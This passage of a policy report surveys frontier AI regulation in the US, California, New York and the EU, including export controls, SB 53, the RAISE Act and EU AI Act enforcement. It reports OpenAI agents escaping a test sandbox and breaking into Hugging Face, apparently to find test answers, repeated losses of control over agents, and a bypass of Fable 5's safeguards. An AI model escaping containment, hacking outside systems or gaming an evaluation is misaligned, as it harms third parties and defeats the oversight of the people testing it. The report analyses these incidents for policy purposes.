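- **Section 3(c), no licensing.** Nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.
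- **Section 4, crime.** The attorney general gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.
- **Section 5, general provisions.** Agencies keep the powers that other laws give them, and nobody gains a right to sue the government under the order.

The order covers only hacking, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at cyberattacks, even though CAISI tests for biological risks. The order doesn't mention CAISI. It only tells the three lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department, a requirement missing from the May draft, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine still expected CAISI to do much of the testing because it has the expertise. In that case, the government's AI researchers would produce the evidence and the head of an intelligence agency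 would interpret it.

A company that declines to take part faces no penalty, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that it might find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner for other developers' models. Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that a classified threshold lets officials widen or narrow the review without telling the public. Altman said the order "gets the balance right", according to Citizen Digital's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*, and Google and Anthropic praised it too.

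### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no quick way to exclude only foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic described the directive the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, answered questions about it in Congress. He said that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

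The trigger was again a technical finding. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to a later Anthropic statement summarised by MLex (2026). Anthropic said the demonstration it saw revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Outsiders cannot tell who was right, because the directive gave no details of the danger. Anthropic also says the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so cooperating with testers did not prevent the directive.

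On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and did not explain how Anthropic had dealt with the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later, he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

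The Commerce Department could do this because Congress gave it the power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the department require licences for sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad, and sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. The department can impose a requirement on a single company by private letter, without publishing a rule first. It has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

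The June order did not change this power. Section 3(c) states only that section 3 does not authorise licensing, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Pentagon had already used its existing procurement powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

It is less clear that the export law covers what the department did. In Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), lawyers identify several novelties:

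- The department appeared to treat an AI model itself as controlled technology, when earlier controls had concerned its weights or source code.
- It treated using a model over the internet as an export. Its own published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 say that remote access to software is not one.
- It relied on a provision about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but restricted foreigners from every country.

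A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think the department has none now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The department has since lifted the controls, which probably leaves the court little to decide, so the department could try the same argument again. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district is in Silicon Valley, raised the wider consequences in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), and called the action "a significant new application" of export powers.

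The directive was an enforced rule, since an authority used a binding law against a developer, but it set no safety standard that Anthropic could have met beforehand. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a process would protect developers as well as the public, because officials would have to say what was wrong with a model before blocking it.

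### OpenAI's approved customers

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI had tested the model and rated it below the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks. The company said publicly that this kind of approval process should not become "the long-term default", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

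CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. A White House official rejected the report's description, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and pointing to the June order.

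The official seems to be legally right, because OpenAI had received a request and Anthropic a licence requirement. But OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its two best products overnight, so refusing would have been a considerable risk. That threat explains only part of OpenAI's cooperation. The company had been showing the model to officials for about a month, since before the government acted against Anthropic. It had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

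### The unpublished framework

OpenAI had accepted the restrictions partly because the June order promised a regular process by August. On 3 August the White House said the voluntary framework was final, but it did not release the document or say how it would measure models or when testing would begin (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials discussed the framework the next day with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies. The White House had no plans to publish it, and it was unclear whether the text was finished (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). It was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

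Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller AI laboratories were also unhappy about the secrecy. It can put them at a disadvantage, because a large developer with staff in Washington can ask officials what to expect, while a small one may have to plan a release without knowing whether the threshold applies to it. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the public should not have to accept the safety of AI on "institutional faith".

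Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models to pass a published test, and a detailed account of what a model can attack might help attackers. But the June order classified only the benchmarking process. The White House could presumably publish the rules on who gets early access, how long a review takes and how officials choose trusted partners without revealing any test questions.

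The framework appears to go further than the order. Fortune, citing Axios, reports that it would limit employees' access to a model, apparently while the government evaluates it. If so, it would address companies' internal use of unreleased models, which safety researchers have long regarded as a gap. The Hugging Face break-in in July involved an unreleased model. The June order had already set the deadline for the framework, so the break-in cannot have prompted it, but it may have influenced this clause.

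### The accord of 29 September

In September the president turned from testing to how the companies manage themselves, signing an accord at the White House with Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Under the accord, each company would adopt "robust internal controls", monitor them, hire an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the findings.

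Trump called the accord "morally binding", which concedes that it is not legally binding. He said companies would comply because their businesses were at stake if something went wrong and because they would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Companies do have a commercial reason to avoid a disaster, but they bear only part of the damage, as Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued when he called for legal liability and regulation instead. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies already did some of what they promised. Anthropic, for example, was already paying for outside reviews. Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, has more to do to meet the accord, because it has published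 much less about its safety work.

The administration has since created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and none of its three vice chairs is an AI researcher. On 3 December it agreed the first deadlines with the six companies, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

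| What each company will have | Due by |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team watching over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| A public schedule for introducing technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| A basic set of company standards that the controls must meet | End of January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by independent directors (a goal, not a firm commitment) | End of January 2027 |

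The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Such unexpected access fairly describes what went wrong at Hugging Face.

The design closely resembles American accounting law, which since 2002 has required listed companies to keep internal controls over their accounts and an independent board committee to oversee the outside auditor. Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces those rules. But financial auditors work to common standards, a regulator inspects them, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The AI companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If each company writes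 its own standards, an auditor could give a clean report to a company that had promised very little.

### Discoveries and proposals

Federal action in 2026 mostly followed something a model had done or proved able to do. Mythos led to the June order, and the method of bypassing Fable led to the export controls. The summer's break-ins probably explain the accord's emphasis on models getting into systems they should not. Researchers made some of these discoveries while testing products for their employers, and companies took the findings to the government. Amazon's researchers changed federal policy within days, which no open letter has done.

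Researchers' earlier proposals had more influence on the accord's content. Their papers and letters had already proposed government tests before release, outside audits and attention to models used inside companies, and Amodei had asked for embedded evaluators less than three weeks before the accord. The administration adopted the parts that produce information but left out those that would oblige a company to act on it, such as capability thresholds that stop a release or a duty to report incidents to the government.

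### State laws and the next Congress

The administration has tried harder to remove state rules than to write federal ones. In July 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's main tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. According to Common Dreams, a bill Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced that September would impose a temporary moratorium instead.

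Trump's order of December 2025 instead told officials to list objectionable state laws for the attorney general to challenge, and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that kept them, as O'Brien and Miller reported. But a president cannot repeal a state law. The attorney general has to persuade a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress has passed hardly any statutes on frontier AI. The June 2026 order did not mention the subject. California's frontier law remains in force, and the state sued OpenAI in November.

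Several bills would give the federal government the powers it lacks. Senator Warner's bill would require government access to new models 45 days before release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an older proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit advanced systems to an Energy Department testing programme and fine them at least $1 million a day for releasing one without taking part. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties in the House. Congress had passed none of them by early December, and any still pending when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

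Democrats will then control both houses, but to pass a law they will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each. A compromise is possible because each side wants something it cannot get alone. Companies and most Republican leaders want one national standard in place of state laws, and many Democrats want duties that a regulator can enforce. Supporters of regulation face the risk that Congress will override California's law in return for a weaker federal one. The accord could be a starting point, since the president and six companies have already signed it and it says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

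## State laws in California and New York

California's frontier AI law is the clearest American case of researchers' advice becoming a statute, though Congress may still override it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict bill in 2024, asked a group of academics what to do instead, and signed a milder law in 2025. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company the following summer, the new law apparently did not require OpenAI to tell the state, and California sued under much older laws.

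### The bill that Newsom vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and at least $100 million to train. It would also have covered modified versions if another company had spent $10 million or more on the changes, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Before training a model, developers would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill would also have banned the use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers. Outside auditors would have checked each developer every year.

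AI researchers disagreed about the bill. Bengio, Hinton and Russell supported it as the minimum needed for effective regulation, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Newsom to sign it. LeCun opposed it. So did Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu and wanted the state to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist behind the image dataset ImageNet, argued that the bill would hurt universities and small companies. She expected fewer companies to publish their models' weights if the original developer was responsible for what others did with a model and had to be able to shut it down.

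The legislature had partly met that objection by the time it passed the bill in August. Companies had to be able to turn off only the models they directly controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley still opposed the bill (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). Anthropic, which had secured several amendments, said the benefits now probably outweighed the costs.

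Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. This might give people a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", citing as an example the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing. Nine months later, a new administration had renamed the institute and changed its priorities.

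### The expert report

Newsom asked three people to lead the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Li; Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June. Bommasani was one of the two lead writers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes the group's methods as empirical research, historical case studies and modelling.

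The report did not endorse or oppose any bill. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents to the government, that outsiders assess the risks, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It found that the amount of computing used in training was the most attractive of the simple measures for setting thresholds, but that it was best combined with other measures.

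Li was a questionable choice to lead the group because she had campaigned against SB 1047 and had founded an AI company, World Labs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's fiercest opponents. But the group's report favoured compulsory disclosure and outside assessment, which much of the industry disliked, so the industry does not appear to have captured the group.

The influence of the group's report on the next bill is unusually easy to trace. When Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025, it contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. In July, weeks after the final report, he added requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The legislature wrote in the law's findings that the group "recommended sound principles", and Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025), in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and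 Enforcement Steps*, call the March draft the basis of the law.

SB 1047 had already required safety plans and incident reports, so Wiener did not get those requirements from the report. The researchers probably contributed most by making them acceptable to a governor who had vetoed them a year earlier. An opponent of SB 1047 led the group, which made it harder for other opponents to dismiss its advice as alarmism.

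### What survived and what did not

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| **Safety plan** | Required before training | Required, and the developer must publish it |
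| **Dangerous models** | Ban on use or release if the risk of catastrophic harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| **Shutdown** | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Dropped |
| **Outside checks** | Yearly audit | Developer describes how it uses outside assessors |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| **Oversight** | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
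| **Suppliers of computing power** | Must check large customers | Dropped |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the computing cost of training, and 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 mostly requires developers to explain how they intend to prevent certain harms, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to prevent those harms. Both the governor and the companies evidently found the new duty much easier to accept. Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 does not explain the changes, because SB 53 still relies on the amount of computing used to train a model, and its revenue test exempts more developers than SB 1047 did. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

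The experts' influence on SB 53 had limits. They had recommended outside assessment, and an earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement in September 2025. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom signed only after legislators had softened the bill to overcome industry pushback. Wiener told KQED that the aim had been a bill that was "meaningful and impactful" and that the governor would sign. Some companies eventually joined the experts in supporting disclosure, but audits met more resistance.

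The maximum penalties also fell sharply. SB 1047 covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train, so its maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million. Under SB 53, the maximum equals 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. A company could face several penalties at once.

### What SB 53 requires

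The text of the law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), counts any later fine-tuning towards the 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Since January 2026, the main duties have been:

- **Framework.** A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer reviews it at least once a year and has 30 days to publish any material change, with its reasons.
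- **Release reports.** Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, by the time it is released. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
- **Internal use.** Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose themselves.
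- **Incidents.** Every frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to that office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
- **Honesty.** Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large ones may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable.

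California's law does not say how safe a model has to be. A company can write an undemanding framework, and the state's main power is to make the company follow it. No state official tests models or inspects laboratories. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. Cease and colleagues report that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned in late 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", so enforcing the law may come to depend on technical staff as much as drafting it did.

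### New York's RAISE Act

New York began with a stricter bill than California's but ended up with a similar law. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it. She objected in a memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

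The original RAISE Act, like SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million of computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final act uses California's definition of a frontier model and its $500 million revenue threshold. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendments also removed the original act's ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

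New York kept some stricter terms. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the 15 days California usually allows. They will also have to file disclosures, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The most important difference may be a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that this office can make rules. If a definition misses something dangerous, New York may be able to clarify developers' duties by regulation, while California would probably have to pass another bill.

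### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it with the recent release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. The Midas Project argued that this level required special safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

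OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It said the framework required those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive test for this kind of independence and relied on substitute tests and staff judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

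The dispute shows a weakness in a law that holds a company to whatever framework it has written. A vague framework is harder to break, and the company gets the first chance to interpret it. SB 53 limits this slightly. Its good-faith exemption covers a company's statements about its framework but not a failure to follow it. If OpenAI's clarification changed the framework, the company also had to publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

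Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called a breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and by early December it had announced no case over the model.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers, and was running them in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its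 own test was responsible.

By KQED's account, OpenAI did not have to report any of this under SB 53. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. **Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.** The break-in hurt nobody.
2. **A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.** The agents' behaviour fits part of the definition, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escaped OpenAI's control. But the harm was far below the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.
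3. **The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.** OpenAI lost control, but again nobody was hurt.
4. **A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.** This requires no injury, but it does not count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED concludes that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text is less clear, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the fourth category applied, though not the first three. The prosecutor would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, not merely escaped, and that the deception revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.

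SB 1047 would probably have covered the break-in. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt. SB 53's narrower definition therefore made a practical difference within seven months of taking effect.

The gap probably did not delay news of this incident, because OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. It matters more when no outside victim goes public. According to Xinhua, OpenAI later told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Even a reportable incident might have stayed secret, because SB 53 exempts developers' reports to the state from California's public records law.

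Wiener told KQED that the law was still strong but that the work was not finished. An obvious amendment would count a serious escape from a developer's control as an incident even if no one was hurt. Aviation regulators already collect reports of near misses so they can learn from them before an accident.

### Investigations by other states

States without a frontier AI law also responded to the case. Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, demanding that it keep all relevant records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that had led to the break-in until it could show that it was safe. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they believed OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. All fifteen are Republicans, although the Republican administration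 in Washington has been trying to remove state AI rules. Their demand to stop the testing went further than anything in SB 53, but the letter could not compel OpenAI to comply.

Several states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users, and none needed a new AI statute to do so. Florida filed the first case on 1 June 2026, on grounds including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Texas sued in October under consumer protection law. By mid-November at least eight states had brought such cases (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

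### California's lawsuit

Bonta's office announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September, and sued on 16 November. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal bases: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, an 1872 provision that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. That page does not list SB 53.

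Bonta is therefore relying mainly on older, general law. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law allows the state to sue over a business practice that breaks another law. But Bonta is seeking penalties under that law, which are $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. SB 53 would allow up to $1 million.

Three reasons likely explain this choice. The break-in was probably not a reportable incident under SB 53. The older law covers any business practice likely to deceive the public, including statements from before 2026, while SB 53's honesty rule covers only statements about catastrophic risk and safety frameworks. A nuisance claim also lets the state challenge the testing itself, which SB 53 does not restrict.

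Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without enough monitoring, ignored signs that agents had already escaped, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about all of this. The complaint also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office. The objection to being singled out has some force, since Anthropic has also disclosed that its models escaped control, but it would not excuse OpenAI if the court found that its statements about safety were false.

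The fines may be small. They would total $400,000 if the court counted each of the 80 incidents once against both defendants, though they could be much larger if it counted each misleading statement, or each customer who relied on one, as a separate violation. A court order would matter more, because Bonta wants OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up any profits from the alleged violations. It could impose the kind of preventive duty that legislators dropped after SB 1047, though only on one company.

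It is uncertain whether nuisance law extends that far. California cities and counties used it against makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million, but a judge rejected a similar case against opioid makers in 2021. A judge would also have to decide what counts as safe testing, and SB 53 provides no standard to apply.

Researchers' warnings have become evidence in this case. Bonta calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable", and the complaint notes that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It also quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the "meaningful risk" that rapid progress will lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite such warnings, but they may now help show that OpenAI knew what could go wrong.

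On 12 November, four campaign groups used the same approach to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman, Amodei and Musk at length on the dangers of their own products. The groups could not seek SB 53's penalties because only the attorney general can do so. Under the Unfair Competition Law, they must show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult because their complaint is mainly about future disasters.

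Both lawsuits could make companies more cautious about what they publish. SB 53 depends on developers describing their risks candidly, but the state and private plaintiffs can now use those descriptions against them.

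## The EU AI Act and its enforcement

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can examine a frontier model, order its developer to reduce a risk and take the model off the European market. SB 53 gives Californian officials none of these powers. The Commission's AI Office has had its powers since 2 August 2026, but by early December it was known to have used only the mildest, requesting information.

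### Duties for models and duties for uses

The act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for high-risk uses of AI. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations and it can generate language. The model's provider, usually the developer, must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

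Providers have extra duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. Article 51 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) presumes this of any model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. The threshold is a tenth of California's, and low revenue does not exempt a company. A provider may argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also add a smaller model that it considers dangerous, which addresses Newsom's objection to SB 1047 about smaller models.

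A provider has two weeks to tell the Commission that a model has reached the threshold or is going to. It must also:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess the systemic risks and reduce them;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

The act's duty to report incidents is wider than California's because it sets no minimum number of victims. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but apparently had no duty to tell California.

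The high-risk rules depend on what people use AI for, regardless of the model's size. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers will have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee it. Public bodies and lenders will also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use such a system. If a hiring tool runs on a frontier model, the high-risk duties fall on the seller of the tool, and the developer of the model has separate duties. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand.

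### What signing the code changes

Outside researchers drafted the code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories can rely on it as evidence of compliance until formal European standards are available, but signing does not protect them from investigation. A provider that refuses to sign has the same legal duties and must show another way that it meets them.

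Signing the code also affects how officials treat a company. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more, while other companies can expect more requests and will have to answer in more detail. The Commission must also consider commitments made under the code when it sets a fine.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, complaining that the copyright rules went too far, so it must prove by other means that it meets its copyright and transparency duties. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act.

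Mistral signed the code although it received a failing grade in the AI Safety Index, partly because it had not published a full safety framework. The code requires signatories with systemic-risk models to write a framework and give it to the AI Office, but they don't have to publish all of it. Officials may therefore have documents from Mistral that the index's reviewers could not see.

### From a request to a fine

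The Commission can take five steps against a provider, each more severe than the one before.

1. **Information request.** The AI Office asks for documents, such as test results. If the company ignores the request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine it for failing to answer. It can also fine a company for a misleading answer.
2. **Model evaluation.** If the documents are not enough, or if officials need to investigate a systemic risk, they can test the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it.
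3. **Ordered correction.** The Commission can require the provider to comply with the act or reduce a risk. It may negotiate first, and can make any promises the company offers legally binding.
4. **Withdrawal.** The Commission can have the provider restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it.
5. **Fine.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

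The European Commission has unusually strong evaluation powers. Under its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), officials can demand the source code, the weights and at least as much access as the company's own employees have. They can also tell the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. Unlike CAISI and METR, the Commission does not need the developer's consent.

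As *Article 93* is worded, the European Commission can demand that a provider mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so documents alone would not be enough. If there is a threat of serious harm and initial evidence of a breach, the implementing act lets the Commission impose interim measures before it opens a formal case, for instance to keep a model off the market.

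Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can see the evidence, but its own staff can see only part of it. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes further draft rules from October under which any of six kinds of investigative step would restart a five-year time limit on fines, up to ten years in total.

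The maximum fine is much higher than California's. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025, so a 3% fine would be about $12 billion. The €15 million figure is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Actual fines under the AI Act will probably be far smaller than the maximum. In July 2026 the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. That law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's turnover, and Google's fine was roughly a fortieth of that limit.

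### What the AI Office has done

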